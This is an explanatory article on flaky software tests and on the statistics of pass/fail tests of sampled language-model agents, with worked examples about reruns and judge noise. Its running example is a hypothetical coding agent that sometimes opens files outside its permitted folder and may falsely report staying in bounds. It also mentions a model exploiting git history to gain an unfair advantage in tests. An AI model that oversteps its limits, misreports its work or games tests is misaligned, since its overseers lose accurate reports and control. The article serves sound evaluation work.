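# Flaky tests and pass/fail verdicts on sampled model behavior

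## Tests, flaky tests and sampled model outputs

A flaky test is a software test that passes on some runs and fails on others although nobody has changed the code or the test. Software engineers usually rerun the test, set it aside, or make the program draw the same random numbers each time. Tests of large language models can also pass on some runs and fail on others, because the software running the model usually picks each piece of text at random from probabilities the model computes. A model may follow a safety instruction in one run and break the same instruction in the next. This variation is mostly a nuisance in ordinary software, but it can be what a test of a model is meant to measure.

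### Automated tests and continuous integration

An automated test is a short piece of code that runs other code on a known input and compares the result with the one the programmer expects. *Testing Overview* (Bender, 2020), a chapter of *Software Engineering at Google*, gives a simple example in which a test has a calculator program subtract 5 from 2 and asserts that the answer equals −3. The test passes if the assertion holds and fails otherwise. A collection of tests is called a test suite, and the suite for Google's search web server alone contains tens of thousands of tests.

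Programmers keep a test after the code works because later changes can break the code again. An engineer who rewrites the calculator to make it faster may accidentally make it return 3. Such a failure, in something that used to work, is a regression, and regression testing means rerunning the tests after every change. Bender's account of the search web server shows what the practice can be worth. In 2005 the project was in trouble: at one point more than 80% of its releases contained bugs that affected users and that engineers had to roll back. The team's lead then required tests with all new code and had them run continuously, and within a year the number of emergency releases fell by half. (This is Google's own account of one project, with no comparison group.)

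Large teams automate the rerunning. In continuous integration, engineers frequently merge their work into a shared code base, and an automated system builds and tests each merge. Tannenbaum's *Continuous Integration*, another chapter of the same book, describes how Google runs fast, reliable tests before a change enters the shared code and slower ones afterwards. A version that passes every test is "green", and most Google teams build releases from green versions. A failing, or "red", test in the first group blocks the change until somebody deals with it.

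The arrangement depends on a red result meaning that the change broke something. That is a safe assumption for the calculator, because the same code gives the same answer on the same input. The engineer learns as much about that input from one run as from a thousand.

### Flaky tests

Rafi, Sumon and colleagues (2026), in *A Dataset of Reproducible Flaky-Test Failures*, define flaky tests as tests that can both pass and fail on the same version of the code. *Eradicating Non-Determinism in Tests*, an essay published on the software engineer Martin Fowler's website, also requires that there be no "noticeable" change in the code, the tests or the environment. The word "noticeable" matters because something does differ between a passing and a failing run, but nobody was monitoring it.

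A flaky test's result often depends on the order of events inside the computer. Many programs run several threads, which are sequences of instructions that the machine executes side by side. Suppose one thread writes a customer's order into a table while a test on a second thread checks that the order is there. The test passes if the write finishes first. If the operating system happens to run the test's thread first, the table is still empty and the test fails.

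Rafi and colleagues examine a real case from Apache Commons Collections, a library for the Java programming language. The test saves the same empty list of settings twice, once through the library and once through Java's standard code, and asserts that the two outputs are identical. Each output includes the date and time, to the second, so the test passes if both writes fall within the same second and fails otherwise. When Rafi and colleagues put a two-second pause between the writes, the test failed every time. The developers fixed the test by comparing only the first line and the number of lines, after which the pause made no difference. The library had worked correctly, but the original assertion was too strict. A test can also fail because the machine is slow. *On the use of test smells for prediction of flaky tests* (2021) includes a test with a two-second limit that fails whenever a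 resource it needs is not ready in time.

Rafi and colleagues point out that developers often respond to a flaky failure by looking for a bug in their latest change, when the test could have failed without it. Tannenbaum adds that many engineers can waste time debugging the same problem when none of them caused it.

### How a language model produces text

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes how a language model generates text. The model works in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. It takes in all the text so far and computes a score z for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, giving token i a probability of e^(z_i) divided by the sum of e^(z_j) over all tokens j. A sampling program then draws one token according to those probabilities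 and adds it to the text, and the process repeats.

Their example is a customer-support system with four possible next tokens. The last column below applies their sampling method, which draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose interval contains it.

| Next token | Score z | e^z | Probability | Random numbers that pick it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| look up the order | 2.5 | 12.182 | 0.637 | 0 to 0.637 |
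| escalate the case | 1.35 | 3.857 | 0.202 | 0.637 to 0.839 |
| ask a question | 1.0 | 2.718 | 0.142 | 0.839 to 0.981 |
| deny the request | −1.0 | 0.368 | 0.019 | 0.981 to 1 |

A draw of 0.50 leads to a look-up and a draw of 0.90 to a question, with the same model, the same customer and the same message. About one time in fifty the system denies the request. (A setting, temperature, flattens or sharpens the probabilities before the draw.)

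Each token the sampler picks becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next scores, so one different draw can alter everything that follows. In a chatbot, the result may be a differently worded answer. The difference matters more in an agent, a program that lets a model act through tools, such as by opening files or running commands, and feeds the results back to the model in a loop. There, a few different tokens can lead to a different action. A tester can run the system and observe what it does, but cannot list in advance everything the model might do. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10^93 different continuations of only 20 tokens.

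### A behavioral test case

Like the calculator test, a behavioral test case of a model has a fixed input, but a rule replaces the expected answer. The input is a scenario, made up of the instructions, files and tools the model starts with, and the rule defines which conduct passes. A judge, which may be a program, another model or a person, applies the rule to the run and labels it pass or fail. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026) calls a test case a task, a run a trial and a judge a grader.

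The rule is necessary because a model can do the same job in many acceptable ways. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, write that correctness in agents is often "distributional rather than point-valued", meaning that the same request may produce different acceptable responses. They also compare agent tests to flaky tests, because an agent's test may pass in one run and fail in the next with no change to the system. A developer may then be unable to tell whether the failure came from a defect, sampling or a condition in the environment.

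For example, a coding agent might be asked to repair a broken script. Its instructions allow it to read and change files only in the script's folder, but a settings file one level up would make the repair easier. A run fails if the agent opens, changes or creates any file outside the folder. A small program checks this by searching the log of the agent's file operations for paths outside the folder.

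The judge uses the log because an agent may report in its closing message that it stayed within bounds when it did not. Anthropic similarly distinguishes an agent's statement that it has booked a flight from the presence of a reservation in the database. Checking the final state of the disk would not be enough either, since reading a forbidden file does not change it.

Now suppose that the agent stays inside the folder in 90% of runs. Its pass rate p, the true chance that one run passes, is 0.9, and its violation rate q, the true chance that one run fails, is 1 − p = 0.1. Small risks can add up to about this rate. An agent that makes ten separate decisions in a run, each with a 1% chance of leading outside, would break the rule in 9.6% of runs. Anthropic's standard for tests that guard against regressions is a pass rate of nearly 100%, so this agent is not good enough. But the tester does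 not know p or q and must estimate them from a handful of runs, each green or red.

### The chance that every run is clean

The probability that one run is clean is 1 − q, or 0.9 for the folder agent. If runs are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the chances of the next, the probability that two runs are both clean is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Each further run multiplies the figure by 0.9 again. In general, n independent runs are all clean with probability

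(1 − q)^n.

Three runs of the folder test therefore all pass 73% of the time, and ten runs all pass 35% of the time. The table shows the folder agent alongside one that breaks the rule far less often and one that breaks it half the time.

| Violation rate q | 1 run | 3 runs | 10 runs | 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 97% | 90% | 74% |
| 10% (the folder agent) | 90% | 73% | 35% | 4% |
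| 50% | 50% | 13% | 0.1% | almost 0 |

Three green runs make the 50% agent unlikely. They hardly separate the 10% agent from the 1% agent, since both usually produce them.

The formula is valid only if runs are independent. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) distinguishes two kinds of flaky test. In the first, outcomes are independent and come from one unchanging distribution, so ordinary statistics apply. In the second, outcomes depend on what earlier runs left behind or on changes in outside conditions. Tests of agents easily fall into the second group. Anthropic found that Claude had gained an unfair advantage in some internal tests by examining the git history, a record of changes to the files, from previous runs. In the folder test, a run might leave a copy of the settings file inside the folder, and the next run would have less reason to look elsewhere. Anthropic advises starting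 every run from a clean environment.

A clean start does not help if conditions outside the test change. Suppose the agent downloads a component from a server that is down on half of all days. On those days it searches the disk for a copy and leaves the folder in 20% of runs. On the other days it never leaves the folder, so the violation rate over the year is 10%. A tester who does ten runs on a single day has a 55% chance of seeing no violations, compared with the 35% that the formula gives. Runs that share conditions provide less information than the same number of independent runs, and here the error makes the agent look safer than it is.

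MIT OpenCourseWare's *Reading 3*, a text on testing from a programming course, holds that statistical testing works poorly for software. A manufacturer can test 1% of its hard drives and infer the defect rate of the whole lot, but a program may work on a broad range of inputs and then fail abruptly at a single one. This objection mostly doesn't apply to repeated runs of one model test case, because the input stays fixed and each run is a fresh draw, much like a drive from the lot. It does apply across inputs, so a violation rate of 10% in one folder, with one script and one set of instructions, can't be used to infer the rate in a different folder with a password file nearby.

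### What a green or a red result means

Suppose the team adds the folder test to its continuous integration and runs it once for each proposed change. If ten changes arrive in a day and none affects the agent's behavior, there is a 65% chance that at least one will fail the test and an engineer will have to find out why. A change that doubles the violation rate from 10% to 20% will still pass 80% of the time.

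If the judge made no mistake, a red result means the agent did leave its folder, and dismissing it as flakiness would be ignoring a real violation. But a red result doesn't establish that the latest change caused the violation. A green result is even weaker evidence, because an agent that never leaves the folder always passes, and this one passes nine times in ten. The tester has to decide what to conclude from a red or green result when either was possible before the run began.

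## Whether the randomness belongs to the test or to the model

An engineer who sees a test both pass and fail on unchanged code usually suspects the test. The suspicion rests on an argument that engineers rarely spell out:

1. The code under test is deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same result.
2. If the result changes while the code stays the same, the cause must be in the test or in the environment where it runs.
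3. An intermittent failure is therefore weak evidence about whether the code is correct.

*An Empirical Analysis of Flaky Tests* (Luo, Hariri and colleagues, 2014) describes deterministic test outcomes as an important assumption of regression testing. It is reasonable to expect deterministic outcomes from the Apache Commons Collections test described earlier, where the library was correct and only the assertion was at fault.

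The third step can fail even when the first two hold. Luo and colleagues mention a test that failed only when a randomly generated byte was exactly 0, which happens on average once in 256 runs if all values are equally likely. Suppose the function under test always crashes on zero. The function is deterministic and all the variation comes from the test's random input, but the rare failure still exposes a real bug.

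### Intermittent failures caused by the code

The first step is false for many ordinary programs, because their results can depend on which thread runs first. A fault that appears only under some timings is called a race condition.

Luo and colleagues give an example from Apache Hive, a program for querying large data sets. One part of Hive copied a table of settings, entry by entry, while other threads could change it. If a thread changed the table during the copying, Java raised an error, which made several tests fail intermittently. The fault was in Hive, and the developers fixed it by locking the table during the copying.

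It is not rare for a flaky test to come from a fault in the program under test. Luo and colleagues read 201 changes that developers of 51 open-source projects had made to repair flaky tests, and identified the cause in 161. In 74 of these, the test or the program used a result from another process or thread without properly waiting for it. Another 32 involved threads interfering with one another, and in 10 of those the variation came from the code under test. Developers changed the code under test in 38 of the 161 cases, and 94% of those changes fixed a bug, so about one repair in five removed a fault from the program itself. The sample includes only flaky tests that developers repaired, and the share among all flaky tests could be quite different. An engineer at Google, replying to comments on the company's testing blog, put the share at one in six for stable tests that became flaky after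 an identifiable code change.

Berndt, Bach and Baltes (2026), in *Flaky Tests in a Large Industrial Database Management System*, sorted 559 reports of repaired flaky tests for SAP HANA, a commercial database. Interference between threads and similar timing problems accounted for 23% of the reports, and tests that exceeded a time limit for 16%. Defects in the database accounted for 6%, but this may be too low because each report received only one label, so a race condition inside the database could count as a timing problem.

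Both lists sort failures by mechanism. An engineer who wants to know whether the code is faulty also needs to know where the fault is, because a race condition can be in the test or in the product. Wayne Roseberry, commenting on Pirocanac's *Test Flakiness* (2020), a post on Google's testing blog, wrote that he would accept a later pass if the original failure came from outside the product. If the product caused the failure, he wrote, rerunning the test shows only that the fault is intermittent.

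### Four places where a result can vary

A test result can vary because of the test code, the environment, the system under test or the judge. The calculator test needed no separate judge because its assertion always gave the same label to the same output. A model or person acting as judge can label the same output differently on two occasions. The table gives an example of each kind of variation, using the folder test where possible.

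| Source of variation | Ordinary software | Test of an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Test code | The test generates a random byte, which is sometimes 0 | The setup program sometimes forgets to create the settings file |
| Environment | A server answers late | The server from which the agent downloads a component is down |
| System under test | Two threads change the same table at once | The model's sampler draws tokens that lead the agent out of its folder |
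| Judge | Rare, because an assertion applies a fixed comparison | A model acting as judge passes a message once and fails it the next time |

Randomness from the sampler belongs to the system under test if users will get the same sampler and settings. An engineer who tests an agent at one temperature and releases it at another has measured a different system from the one users get.

### Judge noise and model variation

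A judge can make the same mistake every time. Berndt and colleagues found that tests of SAP HANA often expected rows in a particular order although the query did not specify one. Such a test always gives the same label to the same output, but it rejects some correct outputs. The program that searches the folder agent's log could have a similar fault. If it looks only for full paths, it will always miss a file that the agent opened through a path relative to its current folder.

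With judge noise, the label changes while the output stays the same. To detect it, a tester can save one run's log and have the judge label it several times. Any disagreement must come from the judge, because the agent acted only once. This check finds only inconsistency, so a judge that makes the same mistake every time will pass it. Model variation, by contrast, appears when the tester runs the agent several times and the agent does different things.

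A tester who sees only the labels can't separate the two. Let f be the chance that the judge fails a clean run and m the chance that it passes a run with a violation. The share of runs labeled "fail" then tends toward

q(1 − m) + (1 − q)f,

where q is the violation rate. With q = 0.1, m = 0.2 and f = 0.02, the result is 0.08 + 0.018 = 0.098. The tester sees almost exactly the true rate of 10%, but 18% of the red results are false, and the judge has missed one violation in five. An agent that never leaves its folder would also produce 10% red results if its judge wrongly failed one clean run in ten. More runs don't help, since they only bring the tester closer to 0.098.

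### Tests of programs that are random by design

Race conditions are accidental, but some programs use random numbers on purpose. Engineers tested such programs before language models became common, and their practice is the closest precedent in software for testing sampled model behavior.

Dutta, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Flaky Tests in Probabilistic and Machine Learning Applications*, studied 75 reports and repairs of flaky tests in 20 projects built on machine-learning or statistical software. In 45 of them, randomness in the algorithm itself caused the flakiness. Luo and colleagues attributed only 4 flaky tests to random numbers, and Berndt and colleagues also found 4, in a much larger set of reports.

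One of the tests trains a program to play a simple game and checks that its average score exceeds 20. The program sometimes chooses random moves while it learns, so its average score varies from run to run and occasionally falls below 20 even when the code is correct.

Developers most often loosened the assertion, in 15 cases. In one project, a test checked that a model's accuracy on deliberately altered images stayed below 6%. The accuracy was occasionally higher, so the developers raised the limit to 7%. In 12 cases they set a fixed seed, the number that starts the random generator. They removed or disabled the test in 10 cases and marked it for rerunning after a failure in another 10. In 9 cases they repaired the code under test, including a calculation that sometimes crashed on undefined values. A random algorithm can contain an ordinary bug whose intermittent failures are easy to blame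 on the randomness.

Changing a limit from 6% to 7% is partly guesswork. Dutta and colleagues wrote a tool that runs a test at least 30 times with different random numbers, records the value the assertion checks, and uses these values to estimate how often the assertion will fail. The values are more informative than the pass/fail results, because a test can pass thirty times while its values come very close to the limit. The tool found 11 previously unreported flaky tests, and the projects' developers had confirmed 10 of them by the time the paper appeared.

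In *FLEX*, Dutta, Shi and Misailovic (2021) went on to choose the limits statistically. One of their examples tests a program that samples from a specified distribution. The test draws 1,000 samples and compares them with about 10,000 values from the correct distribution using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the two sets' cumulative shares. This distance is 0 if the sets match perfectly and 1 if they don't overlap at all. The assertion required a distance below 0.1, and the test failed in 17 of 500 runs.

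The FLEX tool collected 100 distances and estimated from the shape of the upper end of their distribution that 99.9% of runs would stay below 0.2. The results of a million further runs were consistent with this estimate. The project's developers accepted 0.2 as the new limit. A limit of 1.0 would have almost eliminated the failures, but the test could then have missed bugs that made the program less accurate.

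The method assumes, as Dutta and colleagues state, that the code under test is correct. If it is, the program's usual results show what the limit should be. The folder agent leaves the folder in 10% of runs, and nobody has established that this is acceptable. If a tester set the limit from the agent's own record, the agent would pass because its current behavior had become the standard. The required pass rate, or threshold, has to be based on something else, such as the harm a violation would do.

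The statistical test also uses 1,000 draws at once, so unusual draws have little effect on the result. Each run of the folder test gives one pass or fail, so a tester who wants a comparable measurement has to run the agent many times and check the share of violations.

### The argument that tests of models are different

In the blog post *evals are not flaky tests*, t0yv0 (2025) argues that engineers should not treat tests of models, often called evals, as flaky. The system under test is a language model with its instructions and tools, and its non-determinism is "key and intrinsic" to what it does. A pass is therefore only one observation of an unknown pass rate, like one toss of a biased coin. According to t0yv0, retries can be acceptable in business software when a test depends on an outside company's service and the engineers are confident that their own program is deterministic, because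 the randomness is then outside the system under test. Retrying an eval hides changes in the pass rate that the eval should reveal.

In *AgentAssay*, a technical report on a testing framework for agents, Bhardwaj (2026) similarly writes that software engineers have traditionally treated flakiness as a defect to eliminate, whereas non-determinism is a "feature" of an agent. The framework therefore tests whether an agent passes with sufficient probability.

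Both authors reject the first step of the flaky-test argument, on which the other two steps depend. They are right about sampling, but the first step was already unreliable for ordinary programs with race conditions, so models differ less from other software than the blog post's title suggests. The practical difference is that Hive's developers could remove the variation with a lock, while the makers of an agent usually want some variation in its output.

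"Feature" is also too generous a word for that variation when an agent obeys an instruction in nine runs and breaks it in the tenth. The word does suit an agent that repairs a script in two different, equally good ways, both of which a well-written rule will pass.

Bhardwaj's list of causes is also broad, and includes slow tools and changes to the model's weights as well as sampling. In one scenario from the report, an agent routes 93% of support requests correctly on Monday but 71% on Wednesday, after the provider has silently updated the model. The update makes it a different system, so a tester who pooled the runs from both days would get a pass rate that describes neither system.

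So rejecting the first step doesn't settle what to do with a particular failure, because a test of an agent can also fail for the same reasons as a conventional test. The next three cases are harder to attribute to either the test or the model.

### A tool server that times out

Suppose the agent has to download a component and the server doesn't respond. In business software, t0yv0's exception would seem to allow a retry. But Bhardwaj defines an agent as a combination of instructions, tools, a language model and the program that controls them. If the server is one of the tools, its failure is inside the system under test. The definitions alone therefore don't settle whether a retry is allowed.

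The agent's behavior after the timeout belongs to the model, so violations there count. In the earlier example, the agent responded to an outage by searching the disk for a copy of the component, and it went outside its folder in 20% of those runs. The outage came from the environment, but the agent chose how to respond, and its users will have outages too.

The run may instead have crashed before the agent could do anything. Such a run provides no evidence about the agent's conduct, but it still passes because the test checks only for forbidden actions and the log contains no path outside the folder. If 20 of 100 runs crash this way and the agent violates the rule in 8 of the other 80, the tester will report a violation rate of 8% when the agent's rate is 10%.

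A tester may reasonably exclude outages, but must then exclude every run with an outage, whether it passed or failed. Suppose the server is down in 50 of 100 runs, and the agent leaves its folder in 10 of those 50 and in none of the others. If the tester blames the server and discards only the 10 failures, the remaining 90 runs all pass and the agent appears harmless. If the tester discards all 50 outage runs, the other 50 support a narrower claim, that the agent stays in its folder when the server works.

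It is better to control the outage than to wait for it, by writing one test case in which the server always responds and another in which it never does. Huo and colleagues recommend this kind of fault injection for agents. They also cite evidence that only about 7–8% of tests in open-source agent projects check non-functional requirements, such as security, performance and resilience to failing tools.

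### A judge that relabels the same answer

Suppose a second test case checks whether the agent's closing message honestly lists the files it changed. The judge, a language model, passes the message, but fails the identical message when a tester resubmits it an hour later.

When an evaluator passes a message on one run and fails the same message on another, the case is close to an ordinary flaky test. The message hasn't changed, so the disagreement gives no information about the agent's variability. Bhardwaj's definitions exclude this case because they describe the evaluator as a function that assigns a single value, 0 or 1, to each pair of input and output.

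When a judge's label is disputed, the tester should keep the run and replace the label. Running the agent again would produce a new message and leave the disputed one unjudged. The tester also has to recheck passes, because rechecking only failures removes the judge's false alarms but not its missed violations, which makes the agent look better than it is.

Berndt and colleagues faced the same problem because they used three language models to classify their 559 reports. They asked each model about each report five times, under settings intended to keep the answers constant, and accepted its answer only if at least four of the five agreed. Each model met this standard in more than 88% of cases. They then took a vote among the accepted answers, and people settled the 55 cases in which only two models had given a usable answer and those two disagreed.

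The rule can cause some of the disagreement. Many reports fitted more than one category, for instance when a test exceeded its time limit only on one type of computer. After Berndt and colleagues added written instructions for such overlaps, agreement between the models and human labelers rose from 0.50 to 0.63, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A judge that gives inconsistent verdicts on the closing message may similarly need a clearer definition of an honest list, such as whether it includes a temporary file that the agent created and then deleted.

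### An agent that leaves its folder once in ten runs

In the remaining case, every run starts from the same files, the server works, and a program labels the log without error, but the agent leaves its folder in one run out of ten. This test is flaky by the usual definition, even though the test and its environment are working properly.

Huo and colleagues' distinction between a defect and sampling makes sense for a test that demands one particular wording, where sampling can produce a good answer that the test rejects. The distinction doesn't hold for the folder test. Sampling explains how the agent came to open the forbidden file, but the agent still opened it. If customers give the same agent 1,000 similar tasks a day with the same settings, it will leave its folder about 100 times a day.

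Bhardwaj warns that a single failure "may be statistical noise", and this is correct for some questions. One failure is poor evidence that the agent misses a threshold of, say, 95%, because an agent that meets the threshold will also fail occasionally. It is also poor evidence that the latest change made the agent worse. But a verified violation proves that the agent can break the rule, even if every later run passes. A tester who calls a failure noise should say which of these questions they are answering.

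### Which failed runs a tester may discard

These cases suggest a rule. A tester may discard a run if the log shows that the test case did not take place as specified, provided the tester would also discard a passing run for the same reason. If only the label is in doubt, the tester keeps the run and has its log judged again. Every other failure counts toward the violation rate.

Under this rule, a run can be discarded if there was a crash before the agent's first action or if a settings file that the scenario was supposed to include was missing. An outage is a reason to discard a run only if the tester has specified a working server, and the verdict then applies only to that condition. Passing a rerun is never a reason to discard the original run, because an agent with a violation rate of 10% will usually pass the rerun.

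Applying the rule requires a good log. Huo and colleagues argue that testers should work from the agent's trajectory, the full record of its reasoning, tool calls and the responses it received, because many failures are visible only there. In the outage example, the trajectory shows whether the server's error came before or after the agent left the folder, and an error that came afterwards can't have prompted the violation.

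The pattern of failures across a suite can also help show whether the randomness comes from the test or the model. *Systemic Flakiness* (Parry, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) analyzed data from 24 Java projects whose test suites had each run 10,000 times. Of the 810 flaky tests, 75% belonged to groups that tended to fail in the same runs, averaging 13.5 tests per group. The main causes were unreliable networks and outside services.

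Failures caused by sampling should be more scattered, since each run of each test case uses its own random draws. If twenty unrelated test cases fail within an hour, the tester should suspect a shared cause and check the server first. But a silent update to the model or a mistake in the agent's common instructions could also make them fail together, so the tester still needs evidence from the logs before discarding any results.

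Some failures will remain unexplained. Counting them may make the agent look worse than it is and lead to an investigation or a delayed release, but discarding them may remove the rare violations the test is meant to find.

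## Reruns and quarantine

A large software company has too many flaky failures to read the log of each one, so it handles most of them with standard procedures. Rerun on failure repeats a failed test and accepts a later pass. Quarantine removes a flaky test from the set that can block a release. Engineers developed both for tests whose intermittent failures usually have little to do with the product.

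### Google's routine in 2016

Micco (2016) reported in *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* that about 1.5% of the company's test runs gave a flaky result and almost 16% of its tests had some flakiness. Of the cases where a passing test began to fail after a change entered the shared code, about 84% involved a flaky test. The 16% figure depends on how long the tests are observed. According to a later post on Google's testing blog, about 63,000 tests, less than 2% of the total, had a flaky run in a single week.

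The 84% can be so much higher than the 1.5% because real breakages are rare too. If 15 of 1,000 results are flaky failures and 3 more are failures from changes that broke something, flaky failures make up 15 of the 18, or 83%. Micco's 84% isn't quite the share of false alarms, though, since a flaky test can also fail because a change broke the code.

All of a project's tests had to pass before a release, and an average project had about 1,000. At a rate of 1.5%, about 15 would probably fail each time, and somebody had to investigate them. Micco describes the following routine:

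1. When a test fails, the engineer can rerun only the failing tests or have the system rerun them automatically.
2. If somebody has marked the test as flaky, the system reports a failure only when the test fails three times in a row.
3. A monitoring tool tracks how flaky each test is. If the flakiness is "too high" (Micco gives no number), the tool quarantines the test and files a bug asking developers to reduce it.
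4. Another tool looks for shifts in a test's flakiness and tries to identify the code change responsible.

Suppose a test fails by chance in 1.5% of runs. If runs are independent, three such failures in a row happen about three times in a million, so requiring three failures in a row removes nearly all false alarms. A change that breaks the code outright still fails all three runs, although if the test takes 15 minutes, the engineer has to wait 45 minutes to find out. But a bug that makes the test fail in half of its runs produces three failures in a row only one time in eight.

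Micco acknowledged that the three-failure rule encourages developers to ignore flakiness until a test fails three times in a row, and that quarantine "could easily mask a real race condition" or another bug. When a reader asked in the comments how many flaky tests came from real bugs, the reply was that Google did not keep an accurate count.

Leaving flaky failures in test results is dangerous too. Micco reports that developers sometimes dismissed a failure as flaky and later realized that the code had caused it, and he compares them to airline pilots who ignored an alarm. *A Qualitative Study on the Sources, Impacts, and Mitigation Strategies* (2021) describes developers who lose trust in their tests and merge features that contain real failures.

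### Facebook's flakiness score

In the 2020 post *Probabilistic Flakiness*, engineers at Facebook (now Meta) ask how flaky a test is instead of whether it is flaky. They had looked for end-to-end tests (tests of a whole product) that never failed without cause, and had found none.

Their score comes from a model with two probabilities for each test. The first, b, is the chance that the test meets a bad state, in which the code or something it depends on is broken. The second, f, is the flakiness score, which is the chance that the test fails in a good state. In the post's simplest example, the system retries a failed test once and never retries a pass. This gives three possible results, and the last column shows how often each occurs if b is 2% and f is 5%.

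| First run | Retry | Probability | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | None | (1 − b)(1 − f) | 93.1% |
| Fail | Pass | (1 − b) × f × (1 − f) | 4.7% |
| Fail | Fail | b + (1 − b) × f² | 2.2% |

In practice, Facebook has the test results and uses Bayes' theorem to estimate the two numbers from them. A test that often fails and then passes gets a high f, while a reliable test that fails every time for a week because of a faulty configuration gets an f close to zero. The calculation needs no extra runs because ordinary testing already produces the results. Facebook points out that it can't determine whether a particular failure came from the code, its surroundings or chance.

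The model assumes that a test in a bad state never passes and that the state stays the same between a run and its retry. Facebook encourages the latter by fixing the versions of configuration and outside services for all attempts. Under these assumptions, one pass proves that the state was good and that any failure just before it was due to chance. The company's engineers already took a pass as showing that the regression was absent, and a failure as "merely a hint to run the test again". Facebook had no good theoretical explanation for this habit, but it makes sense for code like the calculator, because broken subtraction will still give the wrong answer on a retry.

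The habit makes less sense for an intermittent bug. Some reruns would have passed despite the race condition in Apache Hive, so the resulting failures were flaky by Facebook's definition, and the score would have counted them against the tests.

Facebook used the score to pressure developers. When a test's flakiness began to rise, the system opened a ticket for the test's owner. If the test became much worse or the owner didn't fix it in time, the system stopped running it on proposed changes.

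### How much a rerun can show

Ge and Zhang (2026), in *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions*, studied reruns on GitHub Actions, a widely used continuous integration service. They collected nearly 4.9 million builds (executions of a project's automated process) from 1,960 open-source Java projects. Excluding builds that ran again only because a maintainer had to approve them, 52,610 had been rerun. In 67.73% of these, at least one job both failed and passed on the same code. Developers tend to rerun failures they already suspect are flaky, so the share among all failures is probably lower.

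Of the 35,634 flaky builds, 10,406 needed more than one rerun before a result changed, and extreme cases needed up to 20. The median rerun build took two hours from the start of the first run to the end of the last, compared with two minutes for builds that ran once.

Even a long series of failures doesn't prove that the code is at fault. Ge and Zhang wrote a program that reran failed jobs up to ten times, then read the logs of 50 jobs that had failed on all ten reruns and judged four of them to be flaky. A pass on a rerun can mislead as well, because some jobs passed only after somebody had added a missing label to the proposed change or renewed an expired access token, with no change to the code.

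Reruns are least informative when failures are very rare. For *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025), Kim, Khoramrokh and colleagues ran the tests of Qiskit Terra, a library for building quantum circuits, 10,000 times for each of 23 releases. This took about 70 years of processor time. Of 27,026 tests, 62 were flaky, and the median flaky test failed in 9 of 10,000 runs.

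Kim and colleagues describe 10,000 runs as a compromise and "not as a guarantee". If a test fails once in 10,000 runs on average, the chance of at least one failure in n independent runs is 1 − 0.9999^n. This is 9.5% for 1,000 runs and 63% for 10,000, so more than a third of such tests would pass all 10,000 runs.

If the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, about 30,000 runs would raise the chance of catching the failure to 95%. But a test that failed once in 10,000 runs may have a true rate as low as 1.8 in 100,000, the lower end of a 95% confidence interval. Catching a failure that rare with 95% probability takes about 169,000 runs.

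Kim and colleagues warn that these figures are too optimistic if failures come in clusters. One release had no flaky tests in 10,000 runs, although the releases just before and after it had 21 and 18. The code may have changed in between, or the runs for that release may have shared unusual conditions.

Clean reruns are therefore a limited check on a repair. *FlakyGuard* (Li, Behrang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Uber that uses a language model to repair flaky tests. The system runs a flaky test 1,000 times to reproduce the failure, and accepts a repair only if the test then passes all of another 1,000 runs. If the test fails once in 1,000 runs on average, a repair that fixes nothing will pass this check 37% of the time.

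The Uber system changes only test code, which presumes that the product is correct. In one example, a test required the program to call a certain function, but the call ran on a separate thread and sometimes hadn't happened when the test ended. A language model given only the test code made the call optional in the test. This stopped the failures, but the test could no longer detect a program that never made the call. When it was also given the product code, the model made the test wait for the call instead.

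### Real bugs among the flaky failures

*The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures* (Haben, Habchi and colleagues, 2023) measured how often the same tests are flaky and also find real bugs. It studied Chromium, an open-source web browser whose test system reruns a failed test up to five times. If any rerun passes, the system labels the test flaky and lets the build pass. Only a test that fails on every attempt counts as finding a fault.

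Each of 10,000 consecutive Chromium builds in 2022 had at least one flaky test, and 2,415 had at least one test that failed on every attempt. In 1,766 (73%) of those 2,415 builds, every test that found a fault had been flaky in some earlier build. If Chromium had ignored every test with a history of flakiness, those 1,766 builds would have passed without any warning.

Haben and colleagues also report that a machine-learning program, which tried to recognize flaky tests by the words in their code, classified 76.2% of fault-triggering failures as flaky. This figure measures the program's errors, not the harm done by reruns. When the program called a failure flaky, it was right 99.2% of the time, but that was easy to achieve because flaky failures outnumbered the others by about 94 to 1.

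The study can't show how many bugs the reruns hide, because it assumes the test system's labels are correct. If a bug makes a test fail in half of its runs, the test will fail six times in a row only 1.6% of the time. Half the time it will pass on its first run, and the bug will go unnoticed. In the remaining 48.4% of cases it will fail and then pass, so the system will label it flaky and add its failures to the 1.8 million flaky failures in the data.

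Rahman and Rigby (2018), in *The impact of failing, flaky, and high failure tests*, counted users' crash reports for builds of the Firefox browser. Builds with all tests passing had a median of two crash reports. Builds with flaky tests had a median of 514 in Beta and 234 in production, close to the 508 and 291 for builds with any failing test.

This association doesn't show that the ignored failures caused the crashes. A build that few people install will get few crash reports whatever its quality, and a build with large changes may have both more failing tests and more crashes. But the figures don't support the idea that flaky failures are harmless.

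### Three attempts at the folder test

Suppose the team runs the folder test up to three times and accepts any pass. The agent stays inside its folder in 90% of runs, so it fails three times in a row with probability 0.1³ = 0.001, and the result is green 99.9% of the time. If a change to the agent's instructions cuts the pass rate to 50%, the result is still green 87.5% of the time, as t0yv0 calculates.

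The table gives the chance of a green result at several pass rates, including under Chromium's rule of one run and up to five reruns.

| True pass rate | One run | Up to three attempts | Up to six attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 99.9999% | almost 100% |
| 90% (the folder agent) | 90% | 99.9% | 99.9999% |
| 50% | 50% | 87.5% | 98.4% |
| 20% | 20% | 48.8% | 73.8% |

If one passing attempt is enough, an agent that leaves its folder in four runs out of five would still pass about half the time with three attempts and about three-quarters of the time with six.

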